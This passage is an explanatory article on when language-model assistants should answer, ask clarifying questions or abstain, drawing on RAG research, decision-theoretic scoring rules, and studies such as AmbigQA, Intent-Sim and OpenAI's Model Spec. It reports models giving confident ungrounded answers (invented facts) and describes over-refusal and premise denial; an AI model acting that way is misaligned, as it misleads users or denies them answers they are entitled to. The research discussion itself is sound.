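# When language models should ask for clarification, and why they invent facts their knowledge base does not contain

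## What can be missing when a model answers a question?

A large language model is a program that writes text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. To answer a question well, it needs to know what the user means and the fact that settles the question, and either can be missing. The user can often clarify the meaning in a few words if the model asks. A missing fact has to come from another source, and if there is none, the model should say that the information is missing. A model can write a fluent answer without knowing the meaning or the fact, so the user may see no sign that anything was missing.

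An imaginary shop uses a language model to answer customers' questions from its help pages. According to the pages, customers have 60 days to return clothing and 14 days to return electronics. The shop also sells mattresses, but the pages don't mention returning them. A customer types, "Can I return this after 30 days?"

In one version of the story, the customer has not said what "this" is. The answer is yes for a coat and no for a laptop. Only the customer knows which one it is, so reading the help pages more closely will not help. The request is an *ambiguous query*, meaning that it has several possible readings, each with its own answer. The term includes requests that leave out a needed detail, as this one does. "Which product is it?" would be a *clarifying question*, which the model asks before or instead of answering, to learn what the user meant.

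In the other version the customer writes "this mattress". The request is now clear, but the assistant is missing a fact, and asking the customer would not help because the customer does not know the rule either. The help pages are the assistant's *knowledge base*, the collection of documents it is meant to answer from. A question that no document in the collection answers, like this one, is an *out-of-knowledge-base question*.

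Whether a missing detail is a matter of intent or fact depends partly on what the assistant can look up. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) includes a rule for shopping assistants that treats colour, size, shipping speed and the destination of a refund as choices only the user can make, and order numbers, product identifiers and policy details as facts the assistant should look up. So if the assistant can open the customer's order history and finds a single coat there, it hardly needs to ask what "this" means.

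### Four combinations

A query can be clear or ambiguous, and the knowledge base can contain the answer or lack it. The imaginary shop example covers all four combinations.

| | The help pages contain the answer | The help pages lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear query | "Can I return this coat after 30 days?" Answer: yes, up to 60 days. | "Can I return this mattress after 30 days?" Search any other source the shop has. Failing that, reply that the information is missing and refer the customer to staff. |
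| Ambiguous query | "Can I return this after 30 days?" Ask which product it is, or give the rule for each. | "Can I swap this?", when the pages contain nothing about exchanges. Reply that the information is missing. Asking which product it is would not help. |

The exchange question is the easiest to mishandle because asking which product the customer means looks helpful. The customer names the product, waits, and then learns that the assistant had no answer for any product.

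A real request can also be ambiguous when the available information covers only some of its possible meanings. The customer who types "this" may own a coat, a laptop or a mattress, and the pages cover only two of those. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling such cases by counting the correct answers that a particular model can produce. In its example, the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, and a given model may have learned both, one or neither. A model that can produce no correct answer should abstain, one that can produce a single correct answer should give it, and one that can produce several should ask for clarification.

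The rule concerns what a model learned in training, but it is easy to apply to a shop's documents too, where it can cause a problem. If the help pages covered only clothing, the set of answers to "Can I return this after 30 days?" would contain only "yes", and a customer asking about a laptop would receive that answer too. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out interpretations of a question that a model can recognise but cannot answer. Stating the assumption in the answer ("If it is clothing, yes") would avoid most of the harm.

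### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Assistants like the shop's often use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which the system searches the knowledge base for passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* and OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide describe much the same procedure.

1. The system cuts every document into short passages. OpenAI's default length is 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each passage overlaps the next by 400 tokens.
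2. A separate program, an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector. A vector here is a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. A database stores the vectors.
3. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and fetches the nearest passages, by default up to ten in OpenAI's service. Shared words are unnecessary. For a question about when people went to the moon, OpenAI's guide gives a similarity of 65% to a sentence about the first lunar landing that has no word in common with it, and 28% to a sentence about eating a moon cake.
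4. The system places the fetched passages in front of the model, together with the question, and the model writes its answer. The passages placed there for one question are the *context*.

The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. Their system scores a passage *z* for a question *x* by multiplying the two vectors together, number by number, and adding up the products:

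p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

Here d(z) is the vector of the passage and q(x) the vector of the question. The model then works out how likely an answer *y* is given each of the top passages, and the system adds these probabilities up, giving more weight to the passages that scored higher:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The simpler procedure that Anthropic describes puts all the best passages into the prompt together, and the model uses them to answer as well as it can.

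The search scores each passage by how close its meaning is to the question, not by whether it answers the question. Some passage is always the closest, even when none contains the answer. For the mattress question, the search will probably return the paragraphs on returning coats and laptops, which closely resemble the question but don't answer it. An operator can set a minimum score, but OpenAI warns that a high minimum may exclude useful passages, and the coat and laptop paragraphs might well score above it anyway.

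The search can also miss an answer that the knowledge base does contain. One cause is that documents are cut into passages, which can lose their context. Anthropic gives the example of a passage from a financial filing that reports 3% revenue growth but names neither the company nor the quarter, because those details were elsewhere in the document. In Anthropic's tests, 5.7% of the relevant material failed to appear among the top 20 passages. The figure fell to 1.9% after Anthropic added a short explanation to each passage, a keyword search, and a second program that re-ranked the results. For a knowledge base under 200,000 tokens, about 500 pages, Anthropic advises skipping the search and putting the whole knowledge base into the prompt. The help pages of many shops would fit. This would prevent missed passages but would not help with the mattress question.

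Researchers use the term *sufficient context* for context that contains enough information for a definite answer. If the context is insufficient, the operator still has to find out why. A better search can find a passage that the first search missed, but if the information isn't in the knowledge base, the operator has to add a new help page.

### Ungrounded answers and invented facts

Besides the context, a model can use *parametric knowledge*, which it learned in training and holds in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When Lewis and colleagues gave the model underlying their first system the words "The Sun", without any document, it completed Hemingway's title *The Sun Also Rises*. On a set of real search questions, their system gave the correct answer in 11.8% of the cases where no fetched passage contained it. They counted this as an advantage over programs that can only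 copy phrases from the passages, which would have scored zero in those cases.

In the shop, the same ability is a hazard. The training text of any large model includes many shops' return policies, so the assistant can easily give a return period for mattresses that is common at other shops. This reply is an *ungrounded answer*, meaning that the knowledge base does not support it, whether it is true or false. If the shop's actual rule is different, the reply also contains an *invented fact*, a false statement that the model presents as fact and that no source supports. The reply is worded just as confidently in both cases, so the customer can't tell from it whether the period is correct.

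How often ungrounded answers are true depends heavily on the subject. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, put 18 questions three times each to three commercial RAG systems whose documents lacked the answers. The system built on Google's Gemini answered in 53 of 54 trials, and 33 of those answers were factually correct. The paper counts all 53 as violations. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the competing systems, so their choice of standard deserves some caution. But *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) uses a similarly strict standard, judging an answer against the retrieved context alone and giving no credit for outside knowledge.

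The test questions concerned public facts, which may well have been in the model's training data. According to do Rosario and colleagues, the same habit would probably produce mostly fabrication on private documents, though they did not test this. Their suspicion seems reasonable, because a model cannot have learned a shop's mattress rule if the shop has never published it, and a correct answer would be luck. A true answer from parametric knowledge may be welcome from a general encyclopedia assistant, but the strict standard fits a shop better, since the customer will take the reply as the shop's own word.

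### The possible responses

The assistant can answer outright, answer with a stated assumption, ask, search again, or abstain.

An answer can state the assumption it rests on, as in "If this is clothing, you have 60 days", or it can be longer and cover every reading of the customer's question. *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, a survey by Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025), compares the longer answer with silently rewriting the query into a precise one and with asking the user. It rates silent rewriting as high in risk, because the user is unaware of it if the guess is wrong, the long answer as low, and asking as free of risk. The last rating is a little generous, since a needless question wastes the user's time. OpenAI (2025) leaves more to judgement in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The assistant should consider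 which of its actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and ask "as appropriate".

Searching again means trying other words or another source, such as the order records. *Abstention* means replying that the information is missing instead of answering. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) does not count it as abstention when an assistant voices doubts and then answers anyway, or keeps searching.

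Abstention can go wrong too. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a test built around Korean financial documents, first sorts replies by whether the conversation and the retrieved passages contain enough evidence to answer. It calls refusing despite enough evidence a "false refusal", and answering without enough evidence a "false acceptance". *Over-refusal* is a broader term for abstaining from a question the system could have answered correctly. *Premise denial* is harder to spot. Suppose a store's help pages don't mention mattress returns, and the assistant writes "There is no return policy for mattresses". The reply sounds careful and close to an abstention, but it asserts without evidence that the policy does not exist.

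### Two lines of research

Researchers have mostly studied missing facts and missing intent separately. As late as May 2026, Baan, Aziz and colleagues wrote in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* that they knew of no recent work that let a model choose among answering, asking for clarification and abstaining.

Research on missing facts took shape with the SQuAD 2.0 dataset. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced it because existing reading tests mostly guaranteed an answer in the text, so a program could do well by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question. For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that a given paragraph could not answer, although it contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. One paragraph mentions a 1937 whaling treaty and, separately, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of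 the treaty, which the paragraph does not give, and the plausible wrong answer is the Act. The best of the three systems tested reached an F1 score of 66.3, where F1 measures overlap with the reference answers on a scale of 0 to 100. Humans scored 89.5, and a program that always abstained scored 48.9. About half of all wrong answers to the unanswerable questions, for both humans and programs, were these plausible ones. The mattress question has the same structure, with "60 days" and "14 days" in the help pages as the plausible wrong answers.

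*Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) criticized SQuAD 2.0 for treating all unanswerable questions alike. Legal experts examined 573 unanswerable questions about companies' privacy policies. Of the relevant ones, 32% were vague or ambiguous. Of those that were relevant and well phrased, 95.7% asked for something a privacy policy could be expected to cover but the company's policy did not. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) similarly sorted 800 questions in six languages and found other reasons that questions went unanswered, including searches that missed an existing article and questions based on a false premise.

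*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known dataset for missing intent. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, and rewrote the question to fit each answer. Over half of the questions in the development and test portions had more than one answer. Many looked clear until somebody read about the subject. For example, the date the first Harry Potter film "came out" could be 4 November 2001, when it premiered in London, or 16 November, when it opened in cinemas. Ambiguity therefore depends on the documents as well as the wording. If the shop gave every product 60 days, "this" would need no clarifying. Min and colleagues wanted a system to list all the answers with their rewritten questions rather than prolong the user's search with a clarifying question.

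RAG appeared in the same spring. When the text they were given lacked the answer, the programs tested on SQuAD 2.0 could only answer with a wrong phrase from it, whereas a RAG model can also answer from its parametric knowledge.

Researchers later used AmbigQA's rewritten questions to test whether knowing what the user meant makes up for missing facts, or the reverse. Baan and colleagues gave six models the precise version of each ambiguous question, with no documents to read. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 59.1% to 68.7% correct, but the much smaller Qwen3-8B rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%. Knowing exactly what the user meant helped the smaller model little when it lacked the fact. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) supplied facts instead, as Wikipedia passages. Across ten models, average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. They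 tentatively suggest that the ambiguous questions gained less because no passage could supply the missing intent. Newer models have since overtaken those in both experiments, so the percentages are dated, but better models will not remove the underlying limit, because a Wikipedia passage cannot record what a particular user had in mind.

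## When is a clarifying question worth asking?

A clarifying question takes the user's time and delays the answer, and often the assistant would have guessed correctly without asking. Whether to ask depends on how likely the best guess is to be right and how the harm of a wrong answer compares with the bother of a question.

### A rule for answering, asking and abstaining

A scoring scheme lets us compare answering, abstaining and asking precisely. A correct answer scores 1, abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*k*, where *k* is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one. With *k* = 4, one wrong answer cancels out four correct ones. Asking a clarifying question subtracts *c* from the score of the answer or abstention that follows.

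Suppose a request is clear and the assistant would answer it correctly with probability *p*. The average score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is at least as good when

p ≥ k / (k + 1)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good (*k* = 1), the assistant should answer once it is 50% confident. At *k* = 4 it needs 80% confidence, and at *k* = 9 it needs 90%.

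For an ambiguous request, let *p* be the probability of the likelier reading, and assume that the assistant knows the answer to every reading. Guessing the likelier reading again scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is the same as 1 − (1 + k)(1 − p). If the assistant asks, it always ends up with the correct answer and scores 1 − c. Asking therefore beats guessing when

(1 + k)(1 − p) > c

The term 1 − p is the chance that the guess is wrong. A wrong guess loses 1 + *k*, because the user misses the benefit of a correct answer and suffers the harm of a wrong one.

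In the imaginary shop, a customer who relies on a wrong return period may lose the refund, so a penalty of *k* = 4 for a wrong answer seems reasonable. Suppose that 60% of the customers who type "Can I return this after 30 days?" mean a coat and 40% mean a laptop. Guessing "coat" scores 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1, abstaining scores 0, and asking scores 1 − *c*, where *c* is the inconvenience of the question to the customer. The assistant should therefore ask if *c* is below 1. If 95% of customers mean a coat, guessing scores 0.75, so the assistant should ask only if *c* is below 0.25.

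The table gives the cost below which asking is better than both guessing and abstaining.

| Probability of the likelier reading | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A clarifying question is not worth asking when one reading of an ambiguous request is very likely and a mistake would do little harm, because even a small interruption would be more trouble than the mistakes it prevents.

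### Where the rule is too simple

The rule assumes that the assistant knows the answer once the user says which reading they meant. If its answer would then be correct only with probability *q*, the advantage of asking over guessing shrinks from (1 + k)(1 − p) to (1 + k)q(1 − p). The help pages do not answer the shop's exchange question under any reading, so *q* is 0 and a clarifying question burdens the user without making a correct answer more likely.

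Several readings can also share one answer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that "this" means a coat, 30% a shirt, 35% a scarf and 5% a laptop. No reading is more than 35% likely, yet "yes, up to 60 days" is correct for 95% of customers. The *p* in the rule should therefore be the combined probability of all the readings that lead to the same answer. Tang and colleagues, who define a clarification as a precise rewording of the user's question, likewise treat two rewordings as equivalent if they have the same answer. They also require a rewording to have only one answer, which must fit the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" is precise, but it does not clarify a question about the snake.

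One wrong answer can also do more harm than another. A laptop owner who is wrongly told "yes" may miss the deadline for a refund, while a coat owner who is wrongly told "no" might only be annoyed and check at the counter. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the first mistake loses 4 and the second loses 1, then with 60% coats and 40% laptops, "yes" scores 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 on average and "no" scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. "No" is the better guess even though a laptop is less likely, but asking still scores higher than both if the penalty for asking is small.

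Finally, the rule applies to each question separately, but earlier questions can affect how users answer later ones. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could teach users to confirm everything automatically. Besides wasting a few seconds, a needless question may then lead the user to approve an important action without checking it.

### Estimating how likely each reading is

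To apply the rule, an assistant has to estimate *p*. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) proposes a method called Intent-Sim, which estimates it by having the language model play the user.

1. The model reads the request and writes a clarifying question.
2. The same model answers that question ten times in the role of the user, with some randomness in its choice of words.
3. A second, smaller model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
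4. The share of replies in each group serves as the estimated probability of that reading.

In one example, a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. The model's clarifying question is whether the user means awards won or nominations. In the simulated replies, 80% choose awards won and 20% choose nominations. In another example, the model has to translate "There, on the trunk" into French, and 60% of the replies refer to the back of a car and 40% to a large storage box. With *k* = 4, guessing "awards won" scores 0, and guessing the car scores −1.

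Intent-Sim then condenses the shares into one number, their *entropy*:

H = − Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of reading *i*. Entropy is 0 when all the replies agree and rises as they spread out. It is 0.72 bits for the Grammy question and 0.97 bits for the trunk. The system asks about the requests with the highest entropy.

To apply the scoring rule, an operator should look at the largest share rather than the entropy. Suppose one request has two readings at 60% and 40%, and another has one reading at 70% and three at 10% each. The second has higher entropy (1.36 bits against 0.97), so Intent-Sim would ask about it first. But a guess is more likely to be wrong on the first request, so asking helps more there.

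Zhang and Choi tested the method on three tasks: answering questions from AmbigQA, the dataset of ambiguous Google queries; translating ambiguous English sentences into French; and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used GPT-3 and two versions of LLaMA-2, all long out of date.

Before testing Intent-Sim, Zhang and Choi measured how much clarification helps. When every possible reading of a question counted equally, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy on AmbigQA from 22.7% to 40.8%, a gain of 18 points. To approximate what people usually mean, they then used only the reading that matched the answer annotators had originally given to each Google query. Clarification now raised accuracy from 51.8% to 61.8%, a gain of 10 points. The rule predicts this smaller gain, since a guess is right more often when people mostly intend the usual reading.

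The value of asking also depends on whether the assistant knows the answer. In the same figures, GPT-3 was wrong 38.2% of the time even after clarification. At *k* = 4, its average score would be −0.91, before subtracting any penalty for asking. Guessing would have scored −1.41, but abstaining every time would have beaten both. In translation, the two LLaMA-2 models' accuracy fell after clarification, from 50% to 43.2% and 40.9%. Zhang and Choi attribute this to the models' weak command of languages other than English.

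The method therefore has to find requests that the model gets wrong but would get right if the user answered a clarifying question. Zhang and Choi compared Intent-Sim with three other ways of choosing these requests: using the probability the model gave to its own answer, asking the model whether it needed a follow-up question, and sampling several answers to measure how much they disagreed. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a request that would benefit from clarification above one that would not. Random ranking scores 0.5.

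Intent-Sim had the highest AUROC in four of the six combinations of task and model, but its scores ranged only from 0.501 to 0.628. It did best with GPT-3 on AmbigQA, where asking about 30% of the questions gave 49% of the improvement from asking about all of them. Choosing questions at random would have given 30%. But measuring disagreement between sampled answers did equally well there, with an AUROC of 0.625 to Intent-Sim's 0.628. With the smaller LLaMA-2 on the sentence-comparison task, using Intent-Sim to choose 30% of the cases gave only 15% of the improvement, which is worse than chance. The idea is sound, but on these results Intent-Sim would be a weak guide for a real assistant.

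Newer models may simulate users better, but they would still draw on the people in their training data, who may not resemble a particular shop's customers. Zhang and Choi acknowledge that what people mean varies with time, place and personal preference. A shop has better evidence in its own records. If past conversations show that 95% of customers who ask about "this" turn out to own clothing, the shop has little reason to simulate them.

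### Does the assistant know the answers?

Intent-Sim estimates how the probability is spread over the readings, but it does not check whether the model can answer any of them. Tang and colleagues worked on that problem by distinguishing *world ambiguity*, the number of correct answers a question has, from *model ambiguity*, the number of those answers a particular model can produce. Larger models generally produced more of the correct answers, but even the strongest one they tested fell well short of the full number.

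Their method, CircleClar, counts the plausible answers to a question. It asks the model several times to list them all. For each answer listed, the model writes a precise question that has that answer. CircleClar then asks the model the precise question several times, starting afresh each time, and keeps the answer only if the model reliably gives it again. For the *Jungle Book* question, a model that lists Scarlett Johansson should write a question about the 2016 film and then name her again. A model that made up a name is less likely to repeat it, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a false answer will still pass if the model gives it consistently.

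CircleClar was tested with four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.5, on 1,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, a cleaned-up set of 100 questions, and 96 ambiguous database requests. It recovered the set of answers best in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The benefit was largest for the smaller models. On AmbigQA, Qwen3-30B scored 24.5 out of 100 when it listed the answers once and 46.3 with CircleClar. GPT-5.5 improved only from 46.9 to 49.3, which hardly seems worth the many extra calls to the model.

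Tang and colleagues also compared CircleClar with four existing methods, including Intent-Sim, at detecting whether a question was ambiguous for a given model. Most of the existing methods did little better than random guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because earlier work had found that they do well at a different task, detecting whether a question is ambiguous in itself. CircleClar was also the best overall at choosing between answering, asking and abstaining. Writing the decision rule into the prompt brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction to ask when the question was ambiguous.

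The scoring rule requires more than a count of answers, because a count treats every answer as equally likely. If a model can produce two answers and 95% of users want the same one, the model asks a clarifying question under CircleClar, but under the rule it guesses unless the penalty for asking is very small. Intent-Sim estimates the probability of each reading (*p*), and CircleClar gives some evidence of whether the model would know the answer once the user had replied (*q*). The rule requires both quantities, so an assistant could run the two methods one after the other, although the repeated sampling would make it slower and more expensive.

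Neither method helps estimate *c*. Zhang and Choi represent the user's patience as a fixed limit on the percentage of requests about which the system may ask. GPT-3.5 was given the possible interpretations and wrote both the clarifying questions and the users' replies, so the experiment didn't measure how much the questions would annoy people. The replies were also always helpful and to the point, which makes asking look somewhat better than it would be with real customers, who may ignore or misunderstand a question. A shop could roughly estimate *c* by counting how many customers leave the chat when the assistant asks them something.

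### Stating an assumption, or answering every reading

An assistant does not have to choose between a silent guess and a question. It can answer for the likelier reading and state that assumption. If the assumption is right, the customer has the answer at once. If it is wrong, the customer can correct it, which takes about as much effort as answering a question would have. The average score is then

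1 − (1 − p)c

This is always higher than the 1 − c for asking, since only the customers with the less likely reading have to reply.

The advantage depends on customers noticing the assumption. Suppose a share *m* of those who meant something else overlook it and act on the wrong answer, which loses 1 + *k* for each of them. The average loss from stating an assumption becomes

(1 − p) [ m(1 + k) + (1 − m)c ]

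Suppose *k* = 4, the penalty for asking a question is 0.2, and one in ten customers overlooks a stated assumption. If 95% of customers mean a coat, the loss from stating that assumption is 0.034, far below the penalty for asking. If only 60% do, the loss is 0.272, and the assistant should ask. The assistant should therefore state its assumption when one reading is dominant and ask when the readings are more evenly split.

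If an agent acts irreversibly on a wrong assumption, such as by sending a message to the wrong person, explaining the assumption afterwards is of little use. The agent can sometimes choose an action that is easy to undo instead. In an example from OpenAI, a user wants an assistant to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to archive the emails so that the user can recover them, and to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing.

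The assistant can also answer each possible meaning of a question. "Clothing can go back within 60 days and electronics within 14" is barely longer than "Which product is it?", and it saves the customer a reply. This works when there are few possible meanings, the answers are short, and the assistant knows every answer.

Many ambiguous questions have several valid answers that a model can list together. Zhang and Choi sorted a sample of the ambiguities in their data by cause, and 44% of those in the question-answering task came from questions of this kind. One example is when West Germany won the World Cup, which a list of years answers. Another 48% came mainly from words or names that could refer to different things. One user asked who wins at the end of *Friday Night Lights*, which is a book, a film and a television series. Answering for all three would reveal two endings the user didn't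 ask about, so a clarifying question seems better.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec describes much the same trade-off in words, instructing the assistant to "weigh the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user". The assistant should first try to fill the gap from the conversation, the user's files or the web. In terms of the rule, this means raising *p* before incurring *c*. It should normally attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear. If it does ask, it should start on the work while it waits for the reply, where possible.

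The document also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order is consistent with scoring a confident right answer 1, no answer 0 and a confident wrong answer −*k*, with hedged answers in between. But the ranking does not show how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so we cannot derive a confidence threshold from it. OpenAI relies on examples instead.

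| Request | Response OpenAI wants | Response OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction | Ask which Rochester |
| The roster of "the giants" | Ask which team, or cover all of them; if the user is known to follow the San Francisco Giants, answer for that team | Guess San Francisco with nothing to go on |
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any shared memories | Write a generic card |
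| Translate this code into JavaScript and output only code | Translate it, with the assumption in a code comment | Ask where the code will run |
| What is this pill for? (blurred photo) | Ask for the name of the medication | Guess ibuprofen |

Most of these fit the scoring rule well. A wrong guess about medication could do serious harm, so *k* is large and a question is a minor inconvenience by comparison. The instruction to output only code suggests that the result may go to a program, which cannot answer a question. The Valentine's card differs slightly because the assistant lacks material rather than having to choose between a few readings, and almost any guess would disappoint.

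The Rochester and Giants examples are harder to distinguish. An assistant could give the San Francisco roster and invite a correction, as it does for the colleges. Perhaps OpenAI thinks that "Rochester" clearly suggests the city in New York, while "the Giants" doesn't clearly suggest either team. But it gives no probabilities, so readers have to guess when an assistant should answer and when it should ask.

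For longer tasks, OpenAI recommends that the assistant list its assumptions and ask the user to confirm them all at once. This saves the user from answering a question at every step. For example, before booking a business trip to London, the assistant lists the dates, a preference for non-stop flights, a budget of $4,000 and the account it will charge, and asks whether this is right.

The section on clarifying questions is a "guideline", the weakest kind of instruction in the document, and context alone can override it. A shop that wants its assistant to ask about the product every time can say so in its own instructions.

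OpenAI published a newer version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as reorganised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, the new section on using context says the model should disclose its assumption or ask, instead of silently deciding, when something is unclear or sensitive or when an action is expensive. In one example, an agent pays a user's bills automatically but checks first if a payee's bank details have changed. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the advice on ambiguous requests as covering all the possibilities if the model can, and otherwise seeking clarification as needed or offering a safer alternative.

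Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, which suggests that the basic trade-off has survived. One change is relevant to clarifying questions, because users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could do before. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The bill-paying example seems to have this problem, because changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud and hardly anybody would want the agent to pay without checking. A bill that is 15% higher than usual would be a harder example.

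Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Either approach must leave much to judgement, because the right values of *k* and *c* differ between a trivia question and a bank transfer, and between a patient user and a hurried one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says of model behaviour in general that greater intelligence does not by itself determine which trade-offs to make. It also describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour, and acknowledges that the models people use do not yet fully match it.

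## Do models ask when a request is ambiguous?

Language models usually answer ambiguous questions without asking what the user meant. Coding agents work on a program over many steps and can write to the user along the way. They ask more often, but how often depends heavily on their instructions.

### Spotting ambiguity and asking about it

Su and Cardie compared how well models detect ambiguous questions with how they respond to them. They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, whose annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear, and used them to give ten models two tests. In the answering test, the model had to answer the question. In the judging test, it read a definition of ambiguity, labelled the question "ambiguous" or "unambiguous", and explained why. Another model, GPT-5-nano, then noted whether each reply from the answering test contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying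 question.

Eight of the ten models correctly labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but in the answering test the models rarely asked for clarification. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, at 4.9%, and seven of the ten asked less than 1% of the time. The models refused to answer even less often than they asked.

The models asked even less often when they were given Wikipedia passages. Haiku's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. In the judging test, GPT-4o's success at spotting ambiguous questions fell from 80% to 62% with the passages, while its accuracy on clear ones rose from 38% to 64%. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, without checking whether they support several answers. This would be a serious weakness in the shop's assistant, which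 is always given passages.

Su and Cardie also sorted the ambiguities into six types, with a seventh category for the rest.

| Type | Example | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Who was the president?" | The year |
| Identity | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Which of several characters with that name |
| Version | "Who played Annie?" | The 1982, 1999 or 2014 version |
| Scope | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | A continent, a front or a single battle |
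| Wording | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" | A literal translation or a cultural symbol |
| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | The American or the British broadcast |

The customer's "this" would fall into the seventh category, which includes references to something the question does not name. When models explained why a question was ambiguous, they pointed to shared names more often than people did, and to scope much less often. Models may overlook scope because a question like the one about the war seems complete, and an answer at any level sounds reasonable.

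### How much do the models know?

Su and Cardie describe their result as "knowing but not showing" and suggest that training rewards models for answering. But the figures of 60% to 80% overstate how well the models recognised ambiguity, because the models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. The table shows results for six of the ten models, tested without Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Labelled ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Labelled ambiguous: clear questions | Asked about: ambiguous questions | Asked about: clear questions |
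|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

If GPT-4o had asked for clarification on every question it labelled ambiguous, it would have asked about 725 of the 1,000, including 263 clear ones. About 64% of the questions it labelled ambiguous really were, compared with 57.5% of the whole sample, so its label is weak evidence that a question is ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B's label is almost no evidence. The average of each model's accuracy on ambiguous questions and its accuracy on clear ones is between 51% and 62%, while random guessing would give 50%.

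GPT-4o even labelled 65% of AmbigQA's precise rewrites ambiguous. The wording of the judging test may have encouraged this. The test defined a question as ambiguous if, among other things, the question could refer to different entities, time periods or contexts, and a model that looks for another possible context can usually find one. The annotators may also have missed some ambiguities in the questions they considered clear.

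The low rates of asking also need some caution. The answering test called for an answer, so asking a question meant departing from the task. The test also counted a reply that covered both readings, which is often the best response, as an answer, so it can't distinguish a silent guess from a reply that deals with the ambiguity without asking.

Some of the gap remains after these corrections. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled ambiguous questions ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones, so their labels were somewhat informative. Yet GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 0.3% of the ambiguous questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2.3%. Haiku asked more often than either, but its rate was slightly higher on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, so ambiguity probably did not prompt its questions.

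All ten models are also old, and the newest GPT model among them is GPT-4.1. The exact Claude versions are uncertain because one table in the paper lists Claude 4.5 models instead of Claude 3.5. More recent evidence comes mostly from agents whose developers or testers gave them a way to ask for clarification.

### When an agent has permission to ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested whether coding agents notice that a request is incomplete. GPT-4o wrote vague summaries of 500 real reports of software problems, leaving out details such as code snippets and error messages. The agent received either the full report or the summary, and could question a simulated user who had the full report. The researchers also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. The neutral instructions told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and the strong ones said that its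 success depended on having all the details.

| Model | Neutral: asked about vague summaries | Neutral: asked about full reports | Strong: asked about vague summaries | Strong: asked about full reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
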